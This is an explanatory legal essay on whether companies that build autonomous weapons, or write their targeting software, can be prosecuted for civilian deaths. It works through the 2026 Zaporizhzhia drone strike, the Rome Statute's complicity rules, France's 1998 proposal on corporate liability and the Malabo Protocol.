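# Corporate criminal liability in international law and the makers of autonomous weapons

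## Who can be prosecuted today when an autonomous weapon kills civilians

Corporate criminal liability is the conviction and punishment of a company itself, as distinct from its directors or staff. Many countries allow it, but the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague, which tries genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression, can try only human beings. Autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated, have revived an old argument about whether trying only individuals is enough. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Frequently asked questions* (2026) treats these weapons separately from decision-support systems, which advise a human who then decides. The makers of an autonomous weapon, meaning the companies that build it or write its targeting software, decide in advance much of what a soldier would otherwise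 decide on the spot.

### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone flying towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, in south-eastern Ukraine, hit a wall and exploded. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48. According to Kramer's *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (The New York Times, 2026), human operators had programmed the drone to travel to that station. Once close, it selected its exact target by itself, "most likely propane tanks", which its software had been trained to recognise. *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (The Insider, 2026) adds that the drone failed to get round a building next to the station.

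The evidence comes from Ukrainian officers, drone experts and the forensic team that examined the wreckage. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary by the Russian exile news site, the drones carried cameras but no antennas, and the group of about six in which this one flew transmitted no radio signals. This is weak evidence of autonomy, since a drone that flies to preset coordinates doesn't need an antenna either. The software is stronger evidence. Ukrainian officials told Kramer that the drone's computer was unencrypted, so they could read the terrain images that kept it on course and the code showing which kinds of object it would attack. Meduza points out that the reporters saw the wreckage of two other drones, but not of the one that killed. The claim that the fatal drone was autonomous therefore depends on the word of one side in the war, though the details are specific and the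 hardware is real. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, called it the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians.

Several businesses can contribute to a drone like this, and their legal positions are quite different. The airframe was a Molniya, a type that grew out of rapid experiments by civilian engineers outside the formal arms industry, according to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*. Its builder may also have written the targeting software, or a separate developer may have. Such a developer might resemble a Russian group from a separate case. The Insider's *Anthropic says it disrupted a Russia-based operation* (2026) describes how that group used Claude Code, the AI company Anthropic's coding tool, to write and test software for a fully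 autonomous swarm of attack drones. The builder and the developer are both makers because both shape what the weapon will attack.

Nvidia is not a maker in this sense. The computer was its Jetson Orin, a module that costs a few hundred dollars and that it says it sells to "students, developers and startups". Nvidia confirmed the identification from photographs and said that it doesn't sell the module in Russia, that resellers offer it widely, and that it cannot track each device, The Insider reports. Ukrainian military intelligence has since found the same module in a new Russian cruise missile, with markings that date its manufacture to March 2025, well after Western export restrictions began. Nvidia now has every reason to know that some of its modules end up in Russian weapons, but that is far from knowing about any particular attack, let alone wanting it to happen.

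### War crimes and the guilty mind

Killing civilians in war is a war crime only if it is a serious violation of the laws of war for which an individual bears criminal responsibility. The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the ICC, lists the war crimes the Court can try. The most relevant is intentionally directing attacks against civilians (Article 8(2)(b)(i)), which also appears in the Court's warrants for Israel's Benjamin Netanyahu and Yoav Gallant, as Opinio Juris' *Netanyahu and Gallant ICC Arrest Warrants* (2024) notes. Other clauses cover intentional attacks on civilian objects, and attacks on military targets by someone who knows that the harm to civilians will be clearly excessive compared with the expected military advantage.

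For each of these, a prosecutor must prove a mental element, meaning the accused's state of mind. By default, Article 30 requires both intent and knowledge. People intend their conduct if they mean to engage in it, and they intend a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. Knowledge means being aware of a circumstance, or aware that a consequence will normally follow. ICC judges have read "will occur" as requiring near certainty, so taking an unreasonable risk is normally not enough. National legislators can adopt a lower standard, but Chatham House, the London policy institute, thinks the gravity of an international crime weighs against liability without fault.

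Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, doubts that anyone in Zaporizhzhia had that state of mind, because the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". That is true of the three deaths, but a prosecutor might be able to start instead from the choice of the petrol station, which humans made. Local air-defence officials told Kramer that Russia had been aiming its test drones at civilian objects such as pumps and propane tanks, as well as at military recruitment centres. If the station was a civilian object and the operators knew it, sending the drone there was a crime, whether a person or the software picked the tank and even though the drone missed. The defence would reply that fuel can be a military objective, and whether this station was one depends on whom it supplied.

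Prosecution is harder when a drone searches a wide area for a class of object, out of contact with its operators and with nobody choosing where it strikes. Castellanos-Jankiewicz thinks a commander would probably escape prosecution if such a drone killed civilians unforeseeably, and the wording of Article 30 seems to support this.

The obvious defendants are the people who launched the drone or ordered the launch. The ICC has jurisdiction over them because Ukraine has been a member since January 2025, and the Court's jurisdiction covers conduct on a member's territory as well as conduct by a member's nationals (*General Legal Terms*). Jurisdiction does not ensure that a Russian officer would be arrested. Under Article 28, military commanders are also liable for crimes by forces under their effective control if they knew or should have known of the crimes and failed to take reasonable steps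 to prevent or punish them. But a drone is not a subordinate and can't commit a crime, so this rule still requires a guilty human below the commander. *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes* (Scharf and Bazzy, 2026) proposes that judges adapt command responsibility and the law on accessories to AI rather than move to strict liability. Its case study is decision-support software in Gaza, where a human officer still acts on the software's output before a strike. The same rules would be harder to apply to fully autonomous weapons.

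### The company and the people in it

The Court cannot prosecute the company that made the weapon, because Article 25(1) limits its jurisdiction to "natural persons", meaning human beings. A company is a legal person, an entity that the law treats as having its own rights and duties. The negotiators in Rome considered a French proposal to include companies but did not adopt it. The Court can still prosecute a company's agents and employees, including its chief executive, because they are natural persons.

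A legal system that convicts companies needs to define what makes a company guilty. Under the derivative model, which some authors call nominalist, a company is guilty because a particular person in it is guilty, though legal systems differ on how senior that person must be. The model works well for a small firm with a crooked owner but badly for a large one, where work is so divided that nobody may know about the whole crime. The organisational model bases guilt on the company's own policies, practices and combined knowledge. It works better for large firms, but it allows a company to be convicted when no individual in it was guilty, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that criminal punishment requires a guilty mind. The choice between models matters in national courts that can try companies, but it doesn't currently arise at the International Criminal Court, which can't.

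### Complicity: charging a director or an engineer

People who work for makers rarely fire anything. The realistic charge against them is complicity, criminal responsibility for helping another person to commit a crime. The main provision is Article 25(3)(c) of the Rome Statute, and a prosecutor who relies on it has to prove all of the following:

- Somebody else committed or attempted a crime within the Court's jurisdiction. Selling a dangerous weapon is not complicity in anything until then.
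- The accused aided, abetted or otherwise assisted. The article expressly includes "providing the means", which describes an arms delivery rather well. In *Bemba et al.*, a 2016 judgment about bribed witnesses, the trial judges held that the help must have furthered the crime but need not reach any set level of importance.
- The accused was at least aware that the crime would occur in the ordinary course of events. The *Bemba* judges did not demand knowledge of every detail.
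- The accused helped "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime.

The Rome Statute requires a helper to act "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime. This makes it hard to prosecute business people, because an arms company usually aims to make money. The phrase resembles one in the American Model Penal Code, and the *Bemba* judges read it literally. They held that the helper must have aimed to facilitate the offence, and that knowing the help would assist is not enough.

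Older courts required only that a supplier know its product was being used to kill. In March 1946 a British military court in Hamburg tried three men from Tesch & Stabenow, a firm that distributed Zyklon B, a pesticide based on prussic acid, and supplied it to Auschwitz. The product had a lawful use, killing lice, and the defendants said they had known of no other. A former bookkeeper testified to seeing a travel report in which the owner, Bruno Tesch, recorded a conversation with senior officers about using the gas on Jews. The judge advocate, the court's legal adviser, told the court it had to be sure of three facts: that Allied nationals had died from the gas, that the firm had supplied it, and that the accused knew it was for killing people. The court did not have to find that Tesch wanted those deaths rather than just the sales. It sentenced Tesch and the firm's second-in-command, Karl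 Weinbacher, to death, and the British hanged both men.

The court acquitted the third defendant, Joachim Drosihn, the firm's gassing technician. The judge advocate had advised that if Drosihn could neither influence nor prevent the supply of the gas, no amount of knowledge could make him guilty. Engineers at a weapons maker might find his acquittal more relevant to their own position than the hanging of the other two defendants.

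The United Nations' ad hoc tribunals for the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda, set up in 1993 and 1994, kept the knowledge test. The help had to have a substantial effect on the crime, and the helper had to know that it would assist. In 2013 an appeals panel acquitted Momčilo Perišić, the Yugoslav army chief who had kept the Bosnian Serb army supplied, because his aid was not "specifically directed" at its crimes. Less than a year later another panel rejected that requirement. Under *Bemba*, ICC prosecutors have to prove less about the amount of help than prosecutors at these tribunals did, but considerably more about the helper's state of mind.

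Article 25(3)(d), set out in the University of Nottingham's *Common purpose*, may offer a way around the purpose requirement in 25(3)(c). It covers anyone who intentionally contributes "in any other way" to a crime by a group acting with a common purpose, and the contributor need only know that the group intended to commit the crime. Rethinking SLIC's *An arms trade case at the International Criminal Court*, a blog post on secondary liability, argues that people outside the Court often forget this provision and treat purpose as the only mental element for complicity in the Statute. It also suggests that clever attempts to weaken "purpose" in 25(3)(c) may make little difference in real proceedings. The Statute's text supports the criticism, as does the ICC's 2014 conviction of the Congolese militia leader Germain Katanga. The Court convicted him under 25(3)(d) on the basis of knowledge, partly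 for his role in supplying weapons for an attack on a village. However, Katanga was a local commander who knew the attackers and their plans, and few sales directors are in that position.

Scholars disagree about how much these rules help a prosecutor. Hassan and Osman, in *AI-Based Autonomous Weapons and Individual Criminal Responsibility*, conclude that those who provide the means for crimes by autonomous weapons are "highly likely" to be responsible under Article 25(3)(c). That can be true only where the prosecutor can also prove purpose. Aksenova (2021), in *Corporate Complicity in International Criminal Law*, is more cautious, arguing that European companies are arguably complicit in war crimes in Yemen but that whether their officials are complicit under the Rome Statute is a separate question. The legal scholar Tomas Hamilton, who has studied arms transfers under the Statute, found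 that ICC complicity would mostly reach small arms brokers. A broker who finds rifles for one militia may deal with the killers in person, whereas the director of a large manufacturer signs a contract with a ministry, usually with an export licence, and can plausibly say that the customer's crimes were not part of the plan. A supplier like Nvidia, whose module passes through resellers it has never dealt with, is even further removed from the crimes.

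### Two invented cases

Two hypothetical cases help test the rules. In Case A, a commander deliberately attacks a market with an autonomous weapon. The maker's engineers see the target area in the service logs, and its sales staff know that only civilians are there, but no employee knows both facts. The board approves more deliveries. In Case B, a commander aims at military vehicles and the weapon hits a bus. The maker's tests had shown that the weapon mistakes 2 buses in 100 for military vehicles, and the board sold it without telling the buyer about this error rate.

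The service logs in Case A are plausible. *The military AI industry's involvement in armed conflict* (Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, 2026) predicts that many military AI products will need constant monitoring and updates from their suppliers during use, and that some armed forces will rely on the supplier's advice because they don't fully understand what they have bought. Makers of autonomous weapons will therefore often know more about how their products are used than rifle manufacturers do.

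A director in Case A who voted for the new deliveries would almost certainly be acquitted of assisting the commander's crime, and a sensible prosecutor would never bring the charge. The commander's crime is clear enough, an intentional attack on civilians. But weapons delivered after the attack on the market can't have contributed to it, so the prosecutor would need a later attack with the new weapons or would have to rely on the original sale, when there was less to know. The case would then fail on knowledge. The engineers knew some of the relevant facts and the sales staff knew the rest, but guilt at the ICC is personal, so the court can't combine what they knew and attribute it to the director. (Under the organisational model, a court could attribute it to the company.) The prosecutor couldn't prove purpose either, since nothing suggests that the director wanted anything but revenue.

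In a variation of this case, an engineer and a saleswoman put together what they know about the first attack and warn the director in a memo. The director approves the next delivery anyway, and the commander uses it to attack a second market. The Hamburg court of 1946 would probably have convicted the director, who knew about the first attack and had power over the supply. The ad hoc tribunals probably would have too, provided the weapons had a substantial effect on the attack. Under Article 25(3)(c) the outcome is doubtful. The prosecutor could argue that a person who keeps delivering after such a warning has adopted the commander's aim, but the director may just as well have acted for profit, and the accused gets the benefit of the doubt. Article 25(3)(d) looks more promising, with the commander's unit as the group and the memo as proof of knowledge. The defence would still argue that knowing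 about one past attack is not the same as knowing that the unit intends another, though this argument would weaken with each further attack.

In Case B, a complicity charge against the directors fails because nobody else committed a crime. The commander meant to hit military vehicles, so on these facts there was no intentional attack on civilians for the directors to be complicit in, however much they knew about the buses. Whether that leaves an accountability gap, a killing for which nobody can be convicted, is disputed.

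## Why the Rome Statute leaves companies out: the French proposal of 1998

The Nuremberg judges were referring to the German state when they wrote in 1946 that international crimes are committed "by men, not by abstract entities". They were rejecting an argument by counsel for the Nazi leaders that international law binds only states, and that sovereignty protects officials who carry out an act of state. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, cites the judgment for the principle "that individuals can be punished for violations of international law". Lawyers who think that only human beings can commit international crimes often quote the judges' remark, but nobody had asked the judges whether a court can also punish a company.

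The same judges declared three organisations criminal: the SS, the Gestapo together with the SD security service, and the leadership corps of the Nazi Party. Article 9 of the tribunal's Charter allowed such a declaration at the trial of any member. The declaration was meant to make members easier to try. Under Article 10, national courts could prosecute people for having belonged to the organisation, and nobody could reopen the question of whether it was criminal. The tribunal could not punish the organisations themselves. *Corporate Criminal Liability and International Criminal Law* (De Tommaso, 2021) points out that a power to do so would have been useless, since all of them had ceased to exist before the trial. The Allies dealt with the chemical company IG Farben by seizing its property by decree.

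### What France proposed

The committee that prepared the Rome Conference did not settle whether the Court could try companies. Its draft statute, in the United Nations' *Report of the Preparatory Committee* (1998), had two paragraphs of Article 23 in square brackets, which usually marked wording that states had not agreed on. Paragraph 5 would have given the Court jurisdiction over legal persons, except states, for crimes committed on their behalf "or by their agencies or representatives". Under paragraph 6, a company's guilt would not excuse the individuals who had taken part. The wording resembles Article 121-2 of the French criminal code, reproduced in *Criminal responsibility of legal persons*. In a footnote, the drafters reported a "deep divergence of views", with many delegations strongly opposed and some strongly in favour. Some had suggested civil or administrative liability as a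 compromise, but the committee never discussed this thoroughly.

France came to Rome with a different text. Its delegate, Le Fraper du Hellen, introduced it on 16 June 1998, the second day of the conference, in the Committee of the Whole, where all the delegations negotiated. According to the United Nations' *Summary Record of the 1st Meeting* (1998), it rested on five principles:

- An organisation can be responsible only if a human being has first committed a crime within the Court's jurisdiction, and that person remains responsible too.
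- If the person acted on behalf of the organisation or with its assent, the Court may declare the organisation criminal, as at Nuremberg.
- The declaration binds all member states, and nobody may question it afterwards. (Le Fraper du Hellen conceded that this point needed more discussion.)
- Member states must take whatever steps are necessary to give effect to the declaration.
- The organisation may incur penalties, but only fines and confiscation of the proceeds of crime.

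The penalties in the 1998 proposal went beyond Nuremberg but were much milder than those in France's 1996 proposal, which, De Tommaso notes, had included closing a company's premises and dissolving the company. The written version of the 1998 text, in the United Nations' *Official Records, Volume III* (2002), also listed "appropriate forms of reparation", in brackets.

Le Fraper du Hellen said France wanted to build a bridge between countries that accepted the criminal responsibility of organisations and countries that did not. But the text was not an obvious compromise, because it covered a "group or organization of every kind", which would include militias and political parties as well as companies, and it dropped the express exception for states. Delegates who might have accepted fines for companies now also had to consider these other groups and possibly states.

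### The debate of 16 June

Twenty-nine delegations replied that morning, and about half of them wanted no liability for legal persons in the Statute, at least for the time being.

Many countries had no law for convicting companies. This was a problem because of complementarity, the rule that the new Court would act only where national courts were unwilling or unable to. Ukraine's delegate, who liked the French proposal, asked whether the Court would then treat such a country's procedures as ineffective. If so, every case against a company in those countries would go to the Court, while countries that could convict companies could try their own cases. Cuba's delegate raised the same problem, and Iran's thought the provision might discourage countries from joining the Court. But differences in national law can't fully explain the resistance to the proposal. Australia, Cuba, El Salvador and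 Slovenia all recognised the criminal liability of companies or organisations at home, yet all four had doubts about the proposal or opposed it.

Other delegates thought the terms too vague. The Mexican delegate said that the principle of no crime without prior law would require exhaustive standards for deciding when somebody was acting for a criminal organisation. The Thai delegate asked how the Court would know which organisations were criminal. The Cuban delegate pointed out that the organisations at Nuremberg had been known in advance, whereas a permanent court would need a lasting definition. These criticisms of the French text were fair, but they have less force against the bracketed paragraph 5, because a registered company is much easier to identify than a "group". However, the Thai delegate also complained that countries defined a legal person differently.

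Sweden's delegate asked who would represent the company at trial, what would happen if that person was also a defendant whose interests conflicted with the company's, and what would happen if the company closed down to escape responsibility. Kenya's delegate had just suggested that the individual behind the crime would appear on the company's behalf, which is the arrangement that worried Sweden. The question about closure is serious for autonomous weapons, since a small software developer could presumably dissolve itself and carry on under another name.

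Syria's delegate saw a contradiction in prosecuting some legal persons when everyone had agreed not to prosecute states, which are also legal persons. Lebanon's delegate made a similar argument, and Poland's asked how to distinguish an organisation from the state under a one-party government. Poland's question is a good one, but Syria's argument is weaker, because paragraph 4 of the same draft article expressly preserved the responsibility of states under other rules of international law and contained no similar provision for companies.

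The most fundamental objection came from Greece, whose delegate said that all criminal responsibility could be traced back to individuals. Egypt's delegate took a similar view, and Syria's expected the rules on aiding and abetting to be enough. Case A is a problem for the Greek view, because the relevant knowledge is divided among the maker's staff and no individual is guilty. A supporter of the derivative model would answer that the maker has then committed no crime, while a supporter of the organisational model would say that the company knew. The delegates in Rome did not reach this disagreement.

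China's delegate objected that the Nuremberg declarations had been a procedure for trying members and had never been used to prosecute an organisation as such. The objection was correct, and it weakened France's argument that the Statute should go at least as far as the Nuremberg Charter. Singapore's delegate also disliked blanket declarations and preferred the old paragraphs 5 and 6, which treated legal persons the same way as individuals.

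So did Tanzania's delegate, Manongi, who made the most concrete case for including companies. He cited allegations that during the Rwandan genocide companies had stored arms, bought with their own profits, in their warehouses, and that the arms were distributed from there with the full knowledge of the companies' representatives. He wanted the Court to be able to punish both the representatives and the companies, "if only by paying fines or by being liquidated". Jordan, Japan, Tunisia and Kenya all welcomed the French text to some degree, and South Korea supported it on condition that the penalties were limited to fines and confiscation. The supporters of corporate liability were therefore divided between two texts.

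Several delegates thought there was too little time to settle these questions. The Slovenian delegate said that Slovenia had just introduced corporate criminal liability and had needed some forty provisions to do it, so one or two paragraphs would not be enough. The delegate thought the only rational course was to leave the matter to future legislators. The American delegate doubted that the conference could reach consensus and said that failing to do so would not seriously undermine the Court.

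Philippe Kirsch of Canada, the chair, said halfway through the discussion that most delegations considered the French text an improvement. After fifteen more speakers, he spoke only of "substantive difficulties" and referred the question to a working group.

### The narrower text of 3 July

The Working Group on General Principles of Criminal Law, chaired by the Swedish diplomat Per Saland, quickly dealt with the easier part of the article. The United Nations' *Report of the Working Group on General Principles of Criminal Law* (1998), dated 18 June, forwarded the sentence giving the Court jurisdiction over natural persons and left paragraphs 5 and 6 for later. France and the Solomon Islands then led three weeks of informal talks, according to De Tommaso, who relies on an account by the legal scholar Andrew Clapham, a participant in the conference. The result was the United Nations' *Working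 Paper on Article 23, Paragraphs 5 and 6* (1998), dated 3 July. It dropped criminal organisations and returned to companies, which it called juridical persons, but allowed the Court to convict one only under strict conditions.

First, the prosecutor had to charge an individual who had been "in a position of control" in the company when the crime was committed. The law of the country where the company was registered would determine who held such a position. This protected companies from liability for people who had no authority under that law, but it also meant that the test could vary from one country to the next. A crime by an engineer or a regional sales manager would not normally have met this condition.

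That person must also have committed the crime on behalf of the company, in the course of its activities and with its "explicit consent". The paper did not specify who could give this consent. Few boards would record their approval of a war crime in a resolution, which would be the most obvious form of consent.

Finally, the Court could not convict the company without also convicting the individual, although the prosecutor could charge them together or separately and the judges could try them together. If the individual died before judgment or was acquitted, the company would escape conviction. Clapham, whom De Tommaso quotes, describes the company as becoming a sort of "accessory" to the individual's crime.

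This is an unusually strict form of the derivative model. De Tommaso compares the requirement of control with English law, under which only a company's "directing mind" can make it guilty, and the requirement about the company's activities with American federal law. Federal courts can hold a company liable for what an ordinary employee does in the course of the job. The drafters demanded both, and explicit consent as well, which made their rule narrower than either the English or the American one.

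The French proposal would have posed little risk to the maker in Case A, because the Court could not have convicted a company under it unless an individual was guilty. The directors controlled the company but knew too little for any court to convict them, while the engineers and sales staff together knew more but were not in control. The proposal might have made a difference in the variation where a director reads a memo about the first attack and approves the next delivery anyway. If the Court convicted the director and accepted the board's vote as explicit consent, it could also have convicted the company and made it pay. That would be useful because a company can usually pay far more than a director. The proposal suited Tanzania's warehouses, where the companies' representatives allegedly knew everything, much better than a large manufacturer with divided knowledge.

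The French proposal would probably not have covered a state-owned arms maker. The paper defined juridical persons as corporations whose actual or main aim was "private profit or benefit". It excluded states, other public bodies exercising state authority, international bodies and non-profit organisations. A state factory that equips the national army doesn't exist mainly for private profit, and it might also count as a public body. A state-owned company that exports weapons commercially is a less clear case, because its lawyers could argue that profit paid into the treasury is not private. A listed company in which the state merely holds shares would probably have been covered. Two makers could therefore have sold the same autonomous weapon to the same commander, with only the private one at risk of prosecution. This gap followed from the decision to leave states out, and it would have been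 large because governments own many arms makers.

The new definition resolved most of the complaints about vagueness. It did not solve the problem for countries that could not convict companies under their own law, and it did not specify who would represent the company at trial.

### How the proposal ended

The proposal was dropped four days later without a vote. The Working Group met for the last time on 7 July, and in its final report, printed in the United Nations records of the conference, it noted "the deletion" of paragraphs 5 and 6. France may have withdrawn its text at that meeting, but the report records neither a withdrawal nor a reason for the deletion.

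Two participants later explained why companies were left out. According to Biggs, in *International Criminal Law and Corporate Actors*, Saland said that the group ran out of time for some of its more difficult issues, including this one. Scheffer (2016), in *Corporate Liability under the Rome Statute*, also cites the shortage of time and gives two more reasons. He argues that complementarity would not have worked because too few countries held companies criminally liable, and that such a novel rule might have kept many governments from ratifying the treaty. Scheffer led the American delegation, which had been sceptical from the start, but these explanations match what delegates said on 16 June.

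More time might have produced a better text on corporate liability, but probably not agreement. Delegates were short of time, and the news agency IPS reported more than 1,000 bracketed items or options still in the draft at the end of the third week, just when the 3 July paper appeared. But they found time for other hard questions. On the afternoon of 3 July, Saland told the Committee of the Whole that agreement on the responsibility of commanders, "a very difficult article", was a major breakthrough. The United Nations' *Summary Record of the 23rd Meeting* (1998) shows that the committee then passed on a batch of articles without objection and adjourned after fifteen minutes. Working this way required near-unanimity, and about half the speakers had initially opposed corporate liability.

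Lawyers still argue about what the episode proves. Biggs recounts that in 2012 the British and Dutch governments told the United States Supreme Court that the negotiators had deliberately excluded companies. In *Jesner v. Arab Bank* (2018), a case about civil claims against a foreign bank, Justice Kennedy treated the exclusion as evidence that international criminal law rejects corporate liability. Justice Sotomayor, dissenting, thought it reflected only differences between national laws. The conference documents fit Sotomayor's reading better. Greece and Sweden objected on principle, but many others objected to the drafting, the timing or the consequences for their own courts, and the Slovenian delegate expressly left the question to the future.

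### What an amendment would require

Extending the Statute to companies now would require an amendment under Article 121. If the member states can't reach consensus, two-thirds of them must vote to adopt the amendment. Seven-eighths of them must then ratify or accept it before it comes into force. If the court had 120 members, that would mean 80 votes and then 105 ratifications, so 16 countries could block the change by not ratifying it.

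Scheffer suggests a short amendment to Article 25(1) giving the Court jurisdiction over "natural and juridical persons", but further amendments might have to cover evidence, penalties and who represents the company in court, a question Sweden raised in 1998. Scheffer expects countries whose economies depend on multinational companies to resist. A separate protocol, binding only the states that choose to join it, might avoid the seven-eighths rule, though Scheffer thinks it too would be very hard to negotiate and might still need two-thirds of the members to adopt it.

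## The Malabo Protocol and other ways to hold companies liable since 1998

African governments avoided the Rome Statute's amendment rule by writing corporate criminal liability into the statute of their own planned court. In June 2014, at a summit in Malabo, Equatorial Guinea, the African Union adopted the *Protocol on Amendments*, usually called the Malabo Protocol. It would give the planned African Court of Justice and Human Rights the power to try crimes, and Article 46C would allow it to try companies.

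The article began as a proposal for the ICC. Jessie Chella recalls in the *ILA Reporter* (2021) presenting draft provisions on companies for the Rome Statute with the legal scholar Eric Colvin at a conference in Johannesburg in July 2010. The head of the Pan African Lawyers Union was in the audience. The African Union had just hired the lawyers' group to draft the new treaty, and the group's drafters reproduced the provisions.

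The Protocol is not in force. It needs 15 ratifications, and as of June 2026 only Angola had ratified it, according to Ayuko's *The “Impunity Clause” by Another Name*. The court could try only crimes committed after the Protocol enters into force, so it could not try a company for anything the company does now.

### How Article 46C works

Paragraph 1 gives the court jurisdiction over "legal persons, with the exception of States". That wording is much broader than the last text negotiated in Rome, which covered only companies seeking private profit. A state-owned arms maker would probably fall within the Protocol if it is a separate company, but a factory that a ministry runs directly would not.

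Under paragraph 2, a prosecutor can show that a company intended an offence by proving that its policy was "to do the act which constituted the offence". Few companies would write such a policy down, so paragraph 3 lets the judges infer one if it is "the most reasonable explanation" of what the company did. If a maker kept supplying a unit through a series of massacres, and falsified the paperwork each time to hide the buyer, the judges could infer a policy of helping that unit even if no document recorded it.

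Chella compares this with the way courts interpret statutes, looking for the intention that best explains the text even if no individual legislator had it, but concedes that explaining an ambiguous statute is quite different from proving criminal intent. The most reasonable of several explanations may still be more likely wrong than right, and every accused is presumed innocent under Article 46A. The judges would probably have to rule out the other reasonable explanations too. Paragraph 3 would then add little to the ordinary rules of evidence.

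Under paragraphs 4 and 5, a company knows something if there was "actual or constructive knowledge" of it within the company. Constructive knowledge is what somebody should have known, whether or not they did. The information may be divided among the staff, so the court can combine what different employees knew.

Under paragraph 6, convicting the company doesn't excuse the individuals who took part. The article doesn't require the court to convict an individual first, the condition that made the 1998 text so narrow.

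Paragraphs 2 to 5 follow the organisational model, since they base guilt on the company's policy and combined knowledge. Chella classifies the article this way, but *The Future of International Criminal Justice is Corporate* (van Sliedregt, 2025) describes it as a mixture of the two models. Chella's classification seems better because, although the combined knowledge comes from individuals, no paragraph makes the company guilty because one of them is.

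### What the drafters left out

Article 46C has no rule about whose conduct counts as the company's. The Australian criminal code, the best-known example of the organisational model, attributes to a company what its employees, agents and officers do within the scope of their work. Judges applying the Protocol would have to decide whose conduct counts, and whether "corporate personnel" includes contractors and the staff of subsidiaries. Their answer could determine the outcome of a case in which a maker's local subsidiary services the weapons.

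Constructive knowledge is a bigger problem. Most international crimes require an individual to have actually known the relevant facts, so the Protocol would hold companies to a stricter standard than people. Combined with paragraph 5, constructive knowledge might allow a court to convict a company because one employee knew half the facts and another should have found out the rest. Colvin's earlier work guarded against this by counting combined knowledge only if the company's culture had also caused or encouraged the offence. Chella wants to add a similar clause to paragraph 4 to reach companies whose informal habits encourage crime. But the clause would begin with "and", so the prosecutor would have to prove one more thing. It would mostly protect companies that had made an honest effort to prevent crimes, which is a good reason to include it.

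The judges have little national experience to guide them. According to Chella, the Australian Law Reform Commission found that nobody had ever successfully prosecuted a company under Australia's provisions.

### Case A under the Protocol

In Case A, the maker's engineers know where the weapon struck, and its sales staff know that only civilians were there. No one would be liable at the ICC, because no individual knows both facts. Under paragraph 5, the African court could combine the two facts and find that the company knew its weapon had struck a place where there were only civilians.

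That would not be enough for a conviction, because the new deliveries could only have assisted a later attack. If the commander then uses them to attack a second market, the prosecutor must show that the company knew or should have known this would happen, but both pieces of information concern the past. Neither group of employees knew that the commander had hit civilians deliberately rather than by misreading the target. The prosecutor would argue that a company that put the two facts together would at least have asked, and this is a strong argument because constructive knowledge is enough.

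The defence would do better to argue about intention. If "the act which constituted the offence" is the delivery, the company's policy is obvious, because the board approved it. This reading makes paragraph 2 almost meaningless for suppliers, since every sale is company policy. If the act is the attack on the market, paragraph 2 is almost impossible to satisfy, because the maker had no policy of attacking markets and the most reasonable explanation of its conduct is that it wanted to sell weapons.

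The result therefore depends on whether an accomplice must intend the crime. Article 28N, which lists the ways of taking part in an offence, covers anyone who "aids or abets" it. Chella points out that the article has no purpose test like the one in the Rome Statute. Van Sliedregt reads Article 46C(4) to mean that corporate knowledge is sufficient. That overstates the paragraph, which explains how to prove a company's knowledge but not when knowledge is enough. A better reason to think knowledge is enough is that the drafters knew the Rome Statute's wording and left out the purpose requirement. Still, the Protocol has no general rule on the mental element, so the judges could decide either way.

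The choice between a knowledge test and a purpose test has decided real cases. A Dutch court convicted the businessman Frans van Anraat of complicity in war crimes for selling Saddam Hussein's Iraq a chemical that he knew would be used to make mustard gas. In a civil case about the oil company Talisman Energy's business in Sudan, an American court borrowed the purpose test from the Rome Statute, and the company won. The maker in Case A could well be convicted after a second attack under a knowledge test, but would almost certainly be acquitted under a purpose test.

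### Which crimes, which companies and what penalties

The Protocol covers 14 crimes, including war crimes, corruption and money laundering, and does not limit which of them a company can be liable for. The war crimes come largely from the Rome Statute and include intentional attacks on civilians. One addition, which applies only in civil wars, is "launching an indiscriminate attack resulting in death or injury to civilians". For this crime, a prosecutor might not have to prove that the commander wanted to hit civilians, which could matter in Case B.

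The English text of the Protocol also makes it a crime to use "inherently indiscriminate" weapons in international conflicts. A similar clause in the Rome Statute covers only weapons that are comprehensively prohibited and listed in an annex, which the member states have never adopted. The French text of the Protocol keeps this condition and even cites the Rome Statute's amendment provisions, Articles 121 and 123, presumably because somebody copied the clause without adapting it. Under the English text, a maker could be an accomplice to the use of an autonomous weapon that cannot reliably tell civilians from soldiers, whereas under the French text states would first have to ban and list the weapon.

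Article 28N would cover a supplier that aids and abets, "facilitates" or "finances" an offence, or is an accessory before or after the fact. A maker that wiped its service logs to protect the commander might be an accessory after the fact. These categories overlap, which gives prosecutors many options but leaves companies unsure where liability ends. A supplier of general-purpose chips arguably "facilitates" a drone attack, and if constructive knowledge is enough, news reports about its chips in earlier drones might be used as evidence of that knowledge.

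The court could try a foreign company even if its home country had not joined. Under Article 46E *bis*, one of the following is sufficient:

- The conduct took place on a member state's territory.
- The accused is a national of a member state.
- The victim is a national of a member state.
- A foreigner's acts abroad threaten a vital interest of a member state.

The third and fourth grounds go beyond the Rome Statute. If a European maker's weapon killed civilians in a member state, the victims' nationality would give the court jurisdiction even if the maker argued that its own conduct, the sale, took place in Europe.

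Complementarity applies here too, under Article 46H. The article refers to a state that has "prosecuted" or "tried" the accused, which suggests that an administrative fine would not keep a case out of the court. Germany has no corporate criminal liability but can impose administrative fines of up to €10 million, and sometimes more, on companies, as van Sliedregt notes. The African court might therefore try a German company that Germany had already fined.

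Article 43A limits penalties to prison and fines, so the penalty for a convicted company is a fine, which has no maximum. The court may also order forfeiture of property acquired through the crime and reparations to the victims, and it may pay the fines into a trust fund for them. Chella proposes adding dissolution and the closure of premises. A ban on government contracts, which the Protocol also doesn't provide for, would probably deter an arms maker more than either.

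The court's fines could be hard to collect. Member states must enforce them, but other states need not, and a foreign maker may have no assets in Africa. The accused has a right to be present at trial, but the Protocol has no rule on who would appear for a company.

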